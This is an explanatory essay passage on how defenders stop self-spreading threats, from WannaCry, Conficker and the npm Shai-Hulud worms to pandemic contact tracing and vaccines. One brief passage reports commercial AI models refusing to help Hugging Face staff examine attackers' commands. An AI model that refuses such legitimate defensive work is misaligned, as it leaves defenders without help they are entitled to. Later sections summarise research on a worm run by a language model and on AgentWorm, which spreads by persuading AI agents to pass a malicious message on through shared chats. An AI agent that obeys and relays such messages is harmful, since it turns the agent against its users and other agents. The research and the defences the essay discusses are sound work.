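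The registration didn't recover files that the worm had already encrypted. Unpatched computers also stayed vulnerable, and the worm still broke into them and ran briefly before exiting. Kryptos Logic suspected that many organisations didn't know they were infected because they saw no damage, and so had no urgent reason to install the patch. In December 2017 it was still counting at least 100 million contacts a month. One cause was that companies set up new computers from old copies of Windows, and infected neighbours reached those computers before they could download the patch. Mackenzie points out that the patch stops others from breaking into a computer but doesn't stop a worm already there from attacking its neighbours.

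The domain also had to stay online. Attackers tried to knock out Kryptos Logic's servers with floods of junk traffic, some of it from Mirai, a large botnet. If they had succeeded, new copies of WannaCry would have started encrypting files again. The attackers had to sustain these floods, so having more defenders could help. The defenders also had only a few servers to protect, whereas they could not have fought the worm machine by machine. The hosting company OVH helped the servers keep up, and Amazon and Cloudflare offered free resources.

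New versions of the worm soon appeared. On 14 May, Suiche registered the domain used by one of them, and by the time he announced it, the registration had stopped the worm on about 10,000 machines in 76 countries. The next day, according to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017), the security company Check Point registered the domain of another version and saw about one connection a second. In each case, a researcher had to obtain the new version before registering its domain could help anyone.

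Another version, also discovered on 14 May, had no working check, so registering a domain could not stop it. It could spread, but it did not damage files because the archive that held its encryption program was corrupt. Suiche thought the attackers would probably correct this. By the end of 2018, versions without a working check accounted for almost all the attacks that Sophos software detected. The software had blocked the worm 5.1 million times in three months and recorded 12,481 different files. Mackenzie could obtain 2,725 of these files, which made up nearly 98 per cent of detections. All of them bypassed the check and had a corrupt archive, and the most common was the file that researchers had found on 14 May 2017. Sophos detected the original worm only 40 times in those three months, but it had not disappeared. Mackenzie quotes Jamie Hankins, who registered the domain with Hutchins,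 as saying that the switch prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019 alone, which suggests that thousands of computers may still have had the original.

Somebody had made these changes by editing the finished program, without needing the source code, so removing the switch was easy. The world escaped a second wave of encryption partly because the versions that spread best happened to be broken. The broken versions also gave some protection, since the original worm skips machines that already have a version of it. Mackenzie warns against relying on that protection, because a computer that catches WannaCry is probably missing years of other patches too.

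Patching was the one defence that worked against every version. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts in March and April 2017 telling NHS organisations to patch, early enough for them to do so before the attack. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch. Blocking file-sharing traffic at the edge of each network would also have protected the machines. But NHS Digital couldn't force local organisations to act. It had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

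### NotPetya and Conficker

NotPetya, a worm that struck in June 2017, also used EternalBlue. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it had no switch that could stop every copy at once. Researchers soon found that NotPetya would not encrypt a computer if its Windows folder already contained a file with a certain name. Finding this was a best-shot problem, as it had been with WannaCry, but using it was not, because somebody had to create the file on each machine before the worm arrived.

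More searchers could have found the trick sooner, but applying it would have taken the same work. The outbreak would shrink only if the file stopped both the encryption and the spread on enough machines to bring R below 1. Kryptos Logic's end-of-year post lists losses of about $300 million at FedEx, $200 to $300 million at the shipping company Maersk and $135 million in revenue at the drug company Merck, and says most such damage came from a fairly short period of attack.

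Defenders had to repeat their work every day against Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008. Its copies used the date to calculate a list of 250 domains, and the operators could register any of them to send new instructions. Grooten explains that malware authors use such lists to keep control even if they lose all their servers. Researchers worked out the calculation, so defenders could predict the domains and register or block them first. In early 2009, Microsoft, other companies, researchers and the organisations that run internet domains formed the Conficker Working Group to coordinate this work.

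The operators responded with a version that calculated 50,000 domains a day across more than a hundred endings, such as .com and the country codes. This raised the number of domains defenders had to block from 91,000 a year to about 18 million. Working out how the domains were calculated had been a best-shot problem, but blocking them was closer to a weakest-link one, because a single uncooperative registry could leave the operators with usable domains. Another thousand analysts would have helped little at this stage, while each additional registry that cooperated could block a whole group of domains.

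Each copy tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 domains, so one missed domain would reach about 1 per cent of copies that day. If the defenders missed one every day for a month, about 26 per cent of copies would receive instructions. Conficker's copies could also pass updates directly to one another, which gave the operators a route that didn't depend on the domains.

Unlike WannaCry's domain, which made new copies exit, Conficker's domains only carried orders, so blocking them made the botnet harder to use but did not remove the worm from any machine. Owners were slow to remove it themselves. In 2019, more than ten years after Conficker appeared, Mackenzie was still using its traffic as a benchmark for WannaCry's.

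## Recent worms: package registries and AI agents

Blocking Conficker's domains required domain registries around the world to cooperate. The Shai-Hulud worms of 2025 and 2026 spread mainly through npm, a code registry owned by a single company, GitHub. Programmers use npm to share packages, which are pieces of code that other people build into their own software. GitHub counts more than 30,000 packages published there each day.

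When a developer installs a package infected with the Shai-Hulud worm, the worm steals the credentials the developer uses to publish packages. It then publishes infected versions of the developer's own packages, and whoever installs those may become the next victim. The worm is self-propagating because the attacker doesn't have to do anything more, but most of its new copies have to pass through a registry that the defenders control.

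### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido traced the first infected package to about 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025. "Once the first person got compromised, there was no stopping it," he told KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Two other security companies, StepSecurity and Socket, published their findings over the next two days. The US government agency CISA published an alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), on 23 September. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, reported over 500 infected packages.

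The worm returned in November. Eriksen found it late on a Sunday, two days after the first uploads, and CyberScoop reported that this wave had exposed more than 26,000 code repositories on GitHub. Faster waves followed in 2026. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, documented the May waves. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) and SecurityWeek covered the August worm, ChainDrop.

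| Wave | Infected packages | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 500 | Several days |
| November 2025 | Almost 500 | Three days |
| 11 May 2026 | 169 | 42 within six minutes, the rest by the end of the day |
| 19 May 2026 | 323 | About an hour |
| 4 August 2026 (ChainDrop) | More than 430 | 2,212 infected versions in under four hours |

These counts can make the spread look faster than it was. On 19 May the attackers controlled one developer's account with access to hundreds of packages, so a program could publish infected versions of all of them without compromising anyone else. The reproduction number depends on how many new developers have their credentials stolen, which nobody seems to have measured. Suspending that one account early would have prevented much of the wave.

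Security companies that scan new packages now spot the worm quickly. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected an infected package from the company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after its publication on 8 October 2026. At the package's usual 12,000 downloads a week, about 13 copies would have been downloaded by then. Security companies have been much slower to find the worm outside the registry. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* describes a related worm that researchers discovered in October 2026 in 42 GitHub repositories, where it had been active since July. The first investigators had thought it was confined to the attackers' own accounts.

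### What the registry's owner could cut off

GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that GitHub responded to the first wave by removing more than 500 infected packages and blocking new uploads that carried known signs of the worm. Blocking uploads is a form of content filtering, which needed the 40 best-connected internet providers in the simulations of Code Red, whereas GitHub alone could filter every upload to npm. As long as the filter recognises the copies, the worm's reproduction number through npm falls to zero, however many developers have already lost their credentials.

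Recognising the copies is the hard part. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reported that a version of the worm that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning in four new releases, but Aikido caught it. A successor from February 2026 had a component that would use an AI model on the victim's machine to rewrite the worm's code, though it was switched off in the versions researchers found. If attackers switched it on, one filter might no longer catch every copy. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes this component as a sign that its makers planned further versions.

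The need to avoid false alarms also slows the response. GitHub scans every new package version, but a person confirms each detection before the company acts, because wrongly blocking even 1 per cent of uploads would disrupt hundreds of legitimate ones a day. ChainDrop published more than nine infected versions a minute. Reviewers can deal with many versions at once if they recognise them as copies of one worm, but the worm can reach more developers with each hour they spend deciding.

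ChainDrop's copies looked up the address of their control server on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that neither GitHub nor any other single company can edit. Late on 4 August, Unit 42 saw the attackers move the whole worm to new servers with one transaction. Seizing a server would therefore have stopped the data theft only until the next transaction. The worm's spread was easier to stop than the theft, because Microsoft found that it copied itself through npm packages and GitHub repositories, and GitHub can clean both.

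For up to 24 hours after infecting a machine, the worm of 11 May erased the user's files if it found that somebody had cancelled the stolen GitHub credential. Mass cancellation is normally the fastest central response, but here it could have destroyed files on many machines at once. The worm had to be removed from each machine first, and only the machine's owner could do that.

GitHub also can't withdraw the worm from circulation, because somebody published its full source code on 12 May 2026. The attack on 32 Red Hat packages in June used a version derived from that code. Removing every infected package ends a wave, but anyone with the code and one stolen account can start another.

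### Slowing the registry down

A short delay before installation can prevent many infections, because central removal works so well once somebody has noticed the worm. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks in which intruders used stolen credentials to publish malicious packages, including some by Shai-Hulud worms. Users who refused any release less than a day old would have avoided 36 of the 41 malicious releases. The delay can work even if everyone waits, because scanning companies can examine a package before anyone installs it. A few of these companies can therefore protect millions of users.

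GitHub made such a delay the default in July 2026 for Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. Dependabot waits three days before proposing an ordinary update but proposes security fixes immediately. GitHub lists other changes from the same months. Developers can require a second approval before a package goes public, so a stolen credential alone is no longer enough to publish one. Version 12 of npm's software stops packages from running code during installation unless the user allows it.

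One company can offer these standing defences to everyone, but users still have to adopt them. ChainDrop struck in August, after GitHub had announced all these changes, and Microsoft was still advising developers to move to version 12.

A stricter automatic rule can also block the wrong releases. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional setting in pnpm, another program for installing packages, which refuses a release if its proof of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. It blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that its developers had published by hand. The setting could have flagged attacks on only 17.5 per cent of the packages that attackers had targeted, because the others had no earlier proof to compare with. The attackers could have added the missing proof to 15 of the 17 malicious releases that it did flag.

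### An AI-driven worm without a central point

Guan and colleagues built their AI-driven worm to run its language model on captured machines, so it has no registry, control server or AI company for defenders to cut off. They used an open model, released in 2025, that runs on a single graphics processor. If a machine hosting the model goes offline, the other copies of the worm send their requests elsewhere.

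The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average:

- it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities
- it gained full control of 23.1 machines
- it placed working copies of itself on 20.4 machines, or 61.8 per cent of the network

The longest chain of copies had seven generations. Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44 per cent of the time, and failures were usually due to faulty code written by the model. Repeated attempts made up for this, since another copy would later attack a machine that had resisted the first. If the attempts were independent, at least one in five attempts on a machine would succeed 94 per cent of the time. More than a third of the machines still had no copy after a week, which suggests that some resisted every copy for the same reasons.

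Patching one flaw would have stopped WannaCry because every copy got in through that flaw. Guan and colleagues gave their machines many different weaknesses, including default passwords and faulty settings that no software patch corrects. Suppose a worm can use 20 equally common flaws, each machine has one of them, and R is 3. Fixing one flaw everywhere protects 5 per cent of machines and lowers R to 2.85. To bring R below 1, defenders must fix 14 of the 20. If each machine has two of the flaws, they must fix 17, because a machine is safe only when both of its flaws are fixed.

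The worm also used flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Three additional machines had vulnerabilities disclosed in April and May 2026, and the worm could look up the public information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders who need weeks to test and install a patch could be compromised before they finish, even if they start on the day the flaw is disclosed.

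### What the test leaves open

No defender was active in any of these runs. The network had no antivirus or other software that could have interrupted the worm, every machine could reach every other, and the researchers had given each machine at least one exploitable weakness. A real company would also have well-protected machines, and the worm would waste time attacking them. The 61.8 per cent therefore describes an undefended network and is no basis for predicting the damage in a defended one.

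The researchers also chose not to make the worm hide. It left regular traces in network traffic and reused stolen passwords in a recognisable pattern, so monitoring software should have had many signs to detect. They warn that an attacker could use the same model to look for ways to avoid detection.

The main runs also did not test the whole cycle. To run several networks at once, the researchers supplied the model from a shared pool of processors, so the worm always had a model available. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. An attacker who started with one processor might have had to wait much longer for the worm to spread.

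The worm was already slow, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, by about three a day, and then levelled off. If that pattern held elsewhere, a team that could find and clean four machines a day would keep up with the worm indefinitely, as it would with an intruder working by hand. But 33 machines may be too few to reveal exponential growth, and Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and better models to speed the worm up.

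Defenders might still be able to cut off such a worm's access to a model. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have graphics processors. In a company with so few of these machines, defenders could isolate them first and block requests to models outside the network, though they would have to find every machine that could host the model.

An attacker could also have the worm steal access to a commercial model, which might be far more capable than any model that fits on one processor. The February successor to Shai-Hulud collected customers' keys for nine AI providers. Relying on a commercial model would again give defenders a central place to stop the worm, since the provider can cancel a key or refuse a request. Guan and colleagues deliberately left this option out to show that the worm could work without it.

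### Worms that pass between AI agents

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied a worm that spreads by persuading AI agents instead of breaking into computers. They tested it on OpenClaw, a program with over 40,000 active installations that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer and connect it to messaging services. A single message can infect an agent, which then passes the worm on to other agents in shared chats.

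In 2,250 trials with five language models on a private network, the worm succeeded 63 per cent of the time. It succeeded 82 per cent of the time when it spread through add-ons from OpenClaw's public marketplace. In separate tests, it passed through as many as five agents in a row. The chains tended to break because each agent reworded the message before passing it on and lost parts of it. Another agent program, Hermes Agent, had similar infection rates.

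The worm's reproduction number, R, depends on both its 63 per cent success rate and how many new agents each infected agent contacts. If each one tries to infect n agents not yet exposed to the worm, R is about 0.63n, so two new contacts per agent would be enough for growth. With ten, R would be 6.3, and 84 per cent of agents would need perfect protection to stop the spread. Zhang and colleagues don't report the typical number of new contacts, which would settle whether a real outbreak could grow.

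Perfect protection may be available, at least against this worm. OpenClaw has a sandbox setting that limits what an agent can do to the computer it runs on, and switching it on stopped the attack completely. None of the public configurations the researchers examined had it switched on. OpenClaw's developers could protect everyone who installs the update by making the sandbox the default, and the marketplace's operators could remove an infected add-on. Neither group could recall a message already moving between agents in private chats.

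### Defences that copy themselves

Automatic updates can install one team's fix on millions of machines, with permission and without anyone having to visit each one. How fast the fix spreads doesn't depend on a doubling time, because the update servers can supply many machines at once. But automatic updating also helped Shai-Hulud spread, since projects that accepted new package versions automatically also accepted the infected ones. Dependabot's three-day delay is meant to slow infected updates while letting security fixes through.

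Someone still has to write each update. In *Vigilante* (2005), Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge proposed a system that would respond to new worms automatically. Some machines act as detectors and closely monitor the software they run. When a worm attacks a detector, the detector sends out an alert with evidence of the vulnerability. Each machine that receives the alert checks the evidence on an isolated copy of the program, then builds its own filter. Recipients don't have to trust the sender, because a false alert fails the check. In the researchers' simulations, infections stayed below 5 per cent when one in a thousand vulnerable machines was a detector.

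A rough calculation shows why so few are enough. If a share p of the vulnerable machines are detectors, a worm that picks its victims at random infects about 1/p machines before it hits one. If the alert takes a time τ to protect everyone, and the worm doubles every T, the number infected by then is about:

(1/p) × 2^(τ/T)

With p at 0.001, Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds and a ten-second alert, this gives about 2,300 machines, or 3 per cent of the 75,000 that Slammer infected. Doubling the number of detectors halves the number of infections. More defenders therefore help against a self-propagating attack when each defender's discovery automatically protects everyone else, but they can't make up for a slow alert. If the alert took a minute, the worm would have time to infect every vulnerable machine, and halving that total would take more than three times as many detectors.

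The system works because a machine can prove that a given input takes control of a given program. Proving that a package is malicious is harder, so npm still has people check. An attack by an AI-driven worm that logs in with a stolen password would be even harder to prove, because the program that accepts the password is working as intended.

### The Welchia counter-worm

In August 2003, somebody released a self-copying defence without permission. The Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows, and a second worm, Welchia, used the same flaw to enter computers, remove Blaster and try to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia was set to delete itself the following year, but its search for more machines produced so much traffic that it overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems, and in September it put the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants out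 of action for several hours.

Even a well-behaved counter-worm has trouble catching up. Let w be the share of vulnerable machines that the harmful worm has reached and c the share that the counter-worm has reached and patched. If both spread at rate β, and neither can enter a machine that the other holds:

- dw/dt = βw(1 − w − c)
- dc/dt = βc(1 − w − c)

The two shares grow in the same proportion, so the ratio c/w stays constant. If defenders release one copy when the harmful worm has reached 1,000 of a million vulnerable machines, they save only about 1,000 machines. If they release 1,000 copies at that point, they save half a million. A single copy that spreads twice as fast as the harmful worm saves about 380,000.

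Starting with many defenders therefore matters a great deal in this race. Welchia could do better than the equations imply because it also removed Blaster from infected machines. But its makers could not test it on the thousands of different networks it would enter, and the owners of those networks had no chance to refuse. A company with an automatic update system already has its customers' permission and a connection to most of their machines, so it has little reason to release a worm.

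### What copied AI defenders would add

Copies of a capable AI system could take over some of the work that people now do slowly. They could review every suspicious npm package as soon as it is published, with human reviewers correcting mistakes afterwards. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, they would wrongly hold back about 30 packages a day, few enough for people to check. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to search an organisation's network for weaknesses and repair them. This would let defenders find forgotten passwords and faulty settings as thoroughly as the attacker does.

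Running more copies of an AI defender shortens only the work that the copies can do. Suppose a response takes four hours to analyse the worm, eight to test a fix and 36 to get approval from the machines' owners. Making the analysis a hundred times faster cuts the total from 48 hours to about 44. A worm that doubles every 12 hours grows 16-fold in 48 hours and almost 13-fold in 44. Getting the owners' approval in advance would save far more time, and customers already give it when they switch on automatic updates. Defenders also need their AI supplier to permit the work. Hugging Face's staff found this out when commercial models refused to examine their attackers' commands.

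Testing is harder to shorten safely. AI systems can run many tests in parallel, but some faults appear only after hours of normal use, or only on equipment that the testers don't have. An automatic system that installs a faulty fix everywhere could do more damage than a slow worm. Releasing the fix to 1 per cent of machines first would reveal many such faults, but it would leave the other 99 per cent exposed while the defenders watch for problems.

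Some machines will never get a fix, because they are too old for updates, their owners neglect them, or they can't run the defender's software. Adding defenders doesn't change this, and at an R of 10, leaving just over a tenth of all machines exposed is enough to keep a worm growing. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks so that an infected machine can reach only a few others, which protects even devices that nobody can patch. Network owners have to do this before launch, while they have time to find out which connections their work depends on.

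## Pandemic response capacity

Health workers have to isolate patients, trace contacts and give injections one person at a time, whereas a software company can install a fix on millions of computers overnight. But health workers have more time than the people who faced the Slammer worm, because a disease whose cases double every three days leaves weeks to organise a response. Whether extra workers help depends on which part of the response they join.

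### Detection

Within one town, detection is close to a best-shot problem, because one doctor who notices something odd and one laboratory that confirms it can alert everyone else. Between countries, the least-watched place matters most, because a disease can spread there unnoticed before travellers carry it elsewhere.

Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to begin in any of ten countries. Nine of them notice a new disease after ten cases on average, and the tenth notices after 1,000. Across all ten, the average outbreak has reached 109 cases when it is noticed. If the nine faster countries all double their chance of recognising each case, the average falls only to 104.5. If only the tenth country doubles its chance, the average falls to 59.

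A few health workers may be enough to contain an outbreak they catch early. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* simulated a response that combined contact tracing, household quarantine and school closures. When R was below 1.5, fewer than 10 per cent of the simulated outbreaks escaped control, mostly because nobody had detected them. Those that health workers detected in time almost never escaped. The typical contained outbreak had three infections and required tracing two cases. At an R of 1.5, the most demanding contained outbreaks required tracing 58 cases and isolating about 500 people. The plan also closed 90 per cent of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks, so it needed public cooperation as well as staff.

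In practice, detection often comes later than this. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. Where a disease emerges also matters. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (2026), point out that diseases tend to spread faster in cities, but that people there can usually reach a doctor sooner. A new disease is also harder to notice when infections with the same symptoms are in season.

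### Isolation and contact tracing

Once health workers can recognise a disease, they can isolate people with symptoms, then trace and quarantine their contacts. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004), Fraser, Riley and colleagues investigated which diseases these two measures can stop. They modelled the early stage of an outbreak in a community where everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. The model tracked how infectiousness changes after infection and when symptoms appear.

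The outcome depended mainly on two quantities. One was R. The other was θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms, either because the symptoms haven't started or because they never will. If isolation removes a share ε of the transmission that would have followed the first symptoms, each case infects this many others:

R × (1 − ε + εθ)

With perfect isolation (ε = 1), the average patient still infects Rθ people before falling ill. Isolation alone can therefore stop a disease only if θ is below 1/R, so that this number is less than one. Slow isolation has the same effect as a higher θ, because patients go on infecting people while they wait. Extra staff can remove that delay, but they can't prevent transmission that happens before anyone knows the patient is infected.

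Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four diseases from earlier research:

| Disease | R without control measures | Share of transmission without symptoms (θ) |
|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | Below 11 per cent |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20 per cent |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30 to 50 per cent |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Above 80 per cent |

Effective isolation of patients was enough to control SARS, a severe lung disease that appeared in 2002. Isolating 90 per cent of smallpox patients did not guarantee control, but adding contact tracing did, even at the highest plausible R. Influenza was very hard to control even when quarantine and tracing worked 90 per cent of the time. People fall ill about two days after catching it and are infectious for only three or four days, so tracers would hardly have time to reach anyone. Isolation and tracing would have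 done little against the early spread of HIV.

The influenza estimate is the weakest of the four because its upper limit for R comes from one outbreak in a boys' boarding school, where pupils live much closer together than most people do. All the results describe a best case, in which isolation follows symptoms immediately and tracers find every contact of an isolated patient.

The share of contacts that tracers need to reach depends partly on how soon patients isolate. Suppose R is 3, half of transmission happens before symptoms, and every patient isolates as soon as they feel ill. Each case still infects 1.5 people. If tracers quarantine a share c of those people before they infect anyone, 1.5 × (1 − c) can still spread the disease. The outbreak shrinks only if that number is below 1, so c has to be above one third. If patients isolate later, after three quarters of their transmission,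 each infects 2.25 people and c has to be above 56 per cent. These are minimum figures, because tracers reach some contacts too late and can't trace the contacts of undetected cases.

*Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a review of 32 studies, sets a higher target. On a cautious reading of the evidence, health workers need to isolate a patient and quarantine at least 80 per cent of contacts within two to three days of the patient's first symptoms. In one of the models it covers, prompt and thorough tracing cut R from 2.2 to 0.57. In *Efficacy of contact tracing for the containment of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, Keeling, Hollingsworth and Read (2020) used a survey of more than 5,800 people's social encounters to predict that, under effective tracing, fewer than one in six cases would cause infections that tracers missed.

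The evidence from real outbreaks is weaker than the evidence from models. The review rates the evidence from its 14 observational studies as very low certainty, although they all found effects in the same direction. Hong Kong recorded only 1,084 cases and four deaths in the first four and a half months of the pandemic. But places that traced contacts well usually took other measures too, so it is hard to separate the effect of tracing from the effects of those measures.

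Contact tracing also requires enough staff. Hellewell and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, simulated outbreaks that began with 5, 20 or 40 imported cases, and treated outbreaks that reached 5,000 total cases as uncontrolled. They also recorded the peak weekly number of cases that tracers had to handle, because a plan can succeed in a simulation and still need more tracers than a country has. If each case has 30 contacts and one tracer can reach ten people a day, a hundred new cases a day require 300 tracers.

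As long as contact tracers keep up with an outbreak, their efforts add together. Tracing directs them to the people most likely to be infected, so it takes far fewer resources than quarantining or vaccinating everyone. According to *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, contact tracing succeeded against smallpox and SARS but failed against foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock.

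Containment across borders is close to a weakest-link problem, because a region that traces well can still suffer from its neighbours' failures. If the region holds R at 0.8, each imported case leads to five cases on average, counting the import itself (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5). Ten infected arrivals a week lead to about 50 cases, which a competent team may manage. A hundred arrivals lead to about 500, and the region's tracers have no authority to work in the country the travellers came from.

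### Why SARS ended and COVID-19 did not

SARS killed about 800 people before health workers contained it, whereas COVID-19 killed millions and its virus still circulates. The difference in θ explains much of this contrast.

The amount of virus in SARS patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, and detailed studies of case clusters had not confirmed any transmission from people without symptoms. Health workers could therefore be slow to isolate patients and still contain the virus. Late in the Hong Kong outbreak, patients were still waiting two days or more to enter hospital, but most of their infectious period was yet to come. With COVID-19, a substantial share of infections came from people without symptoms, which Thompson and colleagues call a key reason that the virus was not contained.

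The table applies Fraser and colleagues' formula to two imaginary diseases. Both have an R of 3, but people without symptoms cause 10 per cent of transmission in one and 50 per cent in the other.

| Patients isolated at their first symptoms | R if θ is 10 per cent, as with SARS | R if θ is 50 per cent, closer to COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| 75 per cent | 0.98 | 1.88 |
| 90 per cent | 0.57 | 1.65 |
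| All | 0.3 | 1.5 |

For the disease that resembles SARS, raising isolation to 75 per cent is just enough to stop the outbreak growing, and additional staff make it shrink faster. For the other disease, the outbreak grows by half in each round of infection even if everyone with symptoms is perfectly isolated, so more isolation staff could not stop it.

Defenders can still contain the second disease with other measures, such as testing people who feel well, which finds some of the cases that isolation misses, and reducing everyone's contacts, which lowers R directly. Taiwan contained local spread in early 2020 with case isolation, contact tracing and masks. Filonets, Solovchuk and colleagues later modelled this combination in *Investigation of the Efficiency of Mask Wearing, Contact Tracing, and Case Isolation* (2021). Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China also pursued elimination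 for a time. But each success needed renewed effort while other countries kept exporting cases.

COVID-19's speed also made contact tracing harder. If people pass on a disease soon after catching it, contacts may have infected others before a tracer calls. Phone apps that warn contacts automatically can shorten the delay, though their uptake and success varied between countries.

### Protective equipment and treatment

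Masks work without anyone knowing who is infected, which makes them especially useful against a disease that spreads before symptoms. Suppose a share m of people wear masks that block half of the virus, both when the wearer breathes out and when the wearer breathes in. If wearers and non-wearers mix at random, R falls to:

R × (1 − m/2)²

An R of 3 falls to 1.08 if 80 per cent of people wear masks and to 0.91 if 90 per cent do. Masking across a population is close to a summed-effort problem, since each wearer lowers R slightly, but within a hospital ward it is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one unprotected nurse may infect many frail patients.

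Masks that factories start making after an outbreak begins can easily arrive too late. If production takes 90 days to expand and cases double every three days, they could double 30 times before then, enough for one case to become a billion. Other measures would have to slow the disease greatly for those masks to help.

Finding a treatment is a best-shot problem. In June 2020 the British RECOVERY trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already had, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors everywhere could use the result. Giving the treatment still requires local beds, oxygen and nurses, and extra staff can save many lives at this stage.

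However, treatment capacity may do little to stop the spread. *Model-Informed Risk Assessment and Decision Making for an Emerging Infectious Disease* simulated outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, using a disease that can also spread from the bodies of people who have died. Adding isolation beds, protective equipment and health workers didn't meaningfully change the chance of controlling an outbreak, because the simulated health service wasn't short of them. In the crowded capital, Port Moresby, control was likely only if health workers found most of the cases and people also changed their behaviour. In a sparsely populated rural region, finding most of the cases was enough.

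More beds can still help. Thompson and colleagues note that a government may count an outbreak as under control when severe cases stay below a chosen limit, as many governments did when they imposed lockdowns to protect hospitals. More beds raise that limit, but while cases keep doubling, twice as many beds take only one more doubling time to fill.

### Vaccines

Designing the vaccine was the fastest part of the response to COVID-19. Researchers published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later. Any number of additional designers could have saved Moderna at most two days.

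Testing and manufacturing took much longer. Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. *Pandemic preparedness and response* gives the same interval for the first approved vaccines and describes it as unprecedented. The first person outside a trial received a dose on 8 December.

Mass vaccination took longer still. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to cover 20 per cent of people by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization (WHO) aimed for 40 per cent. Both missed their targets because of shortages. Although the vaccines were in principle available to the whole world, only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of that year.

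Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented by fitting a model of transmission to the deaths in 185 countries and territories, then running it again without vaccines. Based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they estimated that vaccination saved 14.4 million lives in its first year, with a plausible range of 13.7 to 15.9 million. The true figure is probably higher, because official counts missed many deaths. The result also depends on how the model assumes people would have behaved without vaccines.

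Starting vaccination earlier and giving doses faster both save lives. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* simulated the campaign in Rio de Janeiro, which gave doses to about 0.4 per cent of the population a day. Starting 30 days earlier at the same rate would have prevented about 31,700 deaths, or 45 per cent of those that occurred after vaccination began. Starting ten days earlier and giving doses about 25 per cent faster would have prevented about 15,100 deaths. Extra vaccinators can increase the daily rate if there are enough doses, but they can't make the first doses arrive sooner.

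Through the 100 Days Mission, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine authorised and in large-scale production within 100 days of the recognition of a new pathogen. According to modelling reported in *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines*, meeting this goal for COVID-19 could have prevented 8.33 million deaths. Further investment in factories and health systems could have raised this to 11.01 million, so about a quarter of the larger total came from added capacity to make and deliver doses.

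In a separate risk model cited in *Pandemic preparedness and response*, the chance of another pandemic as devastating as COVID-19 within ten years is 27.5 per cent, falling to 8.1 per cent if countries roll out effective vaccines within 100 days of discovering a new pathogen. That deadline is demanding because it covers delivery as well as authorisation. Other measures must slow the disease until vaccines arrive, and even if they lengthen its doubling time to ten days, infections can grow a thousandfold in 100 days.

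Preparation can shorten the wait much further when the disease is already known. In 2024, Rwanda had an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. The Sabin Vaccine Institute supplied over 2,700 doses of an experimental vaccine it had already developed. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* reports that health workers began receiving the vaccine within ten days of the outbreak being declared. No such doses would be available for a disease that nobody had studied.

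### Preparedness scores and capacity in 2026

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, but both suffered heavy losses from COVID-19. In a 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no meaningful link between such scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was a better predictor of lower infection rates than the scores were. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for the age of each population and for unreported deaths, and found that higher index scores were associated with fewer excess deaths, though the United States remained an exception.

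So the scores probably measured something real, but they were poor guides to how a particular country would do. One reason may be that an average hides a weak step. For example, good laboratories can't compensate for patients who don't trust the person asking them to stay at home. Suppose one country finds every case but prevents only half of the transmission from each, while another finds three quarters of cases and prevents three quarters of the transmission from each. Both average 75 per cent, but the first prevents 50 per cent of all transmission and the second 56 per cent. If R would otherwise be 2.1, the outbreak grows in the first country and shrinks in the second.

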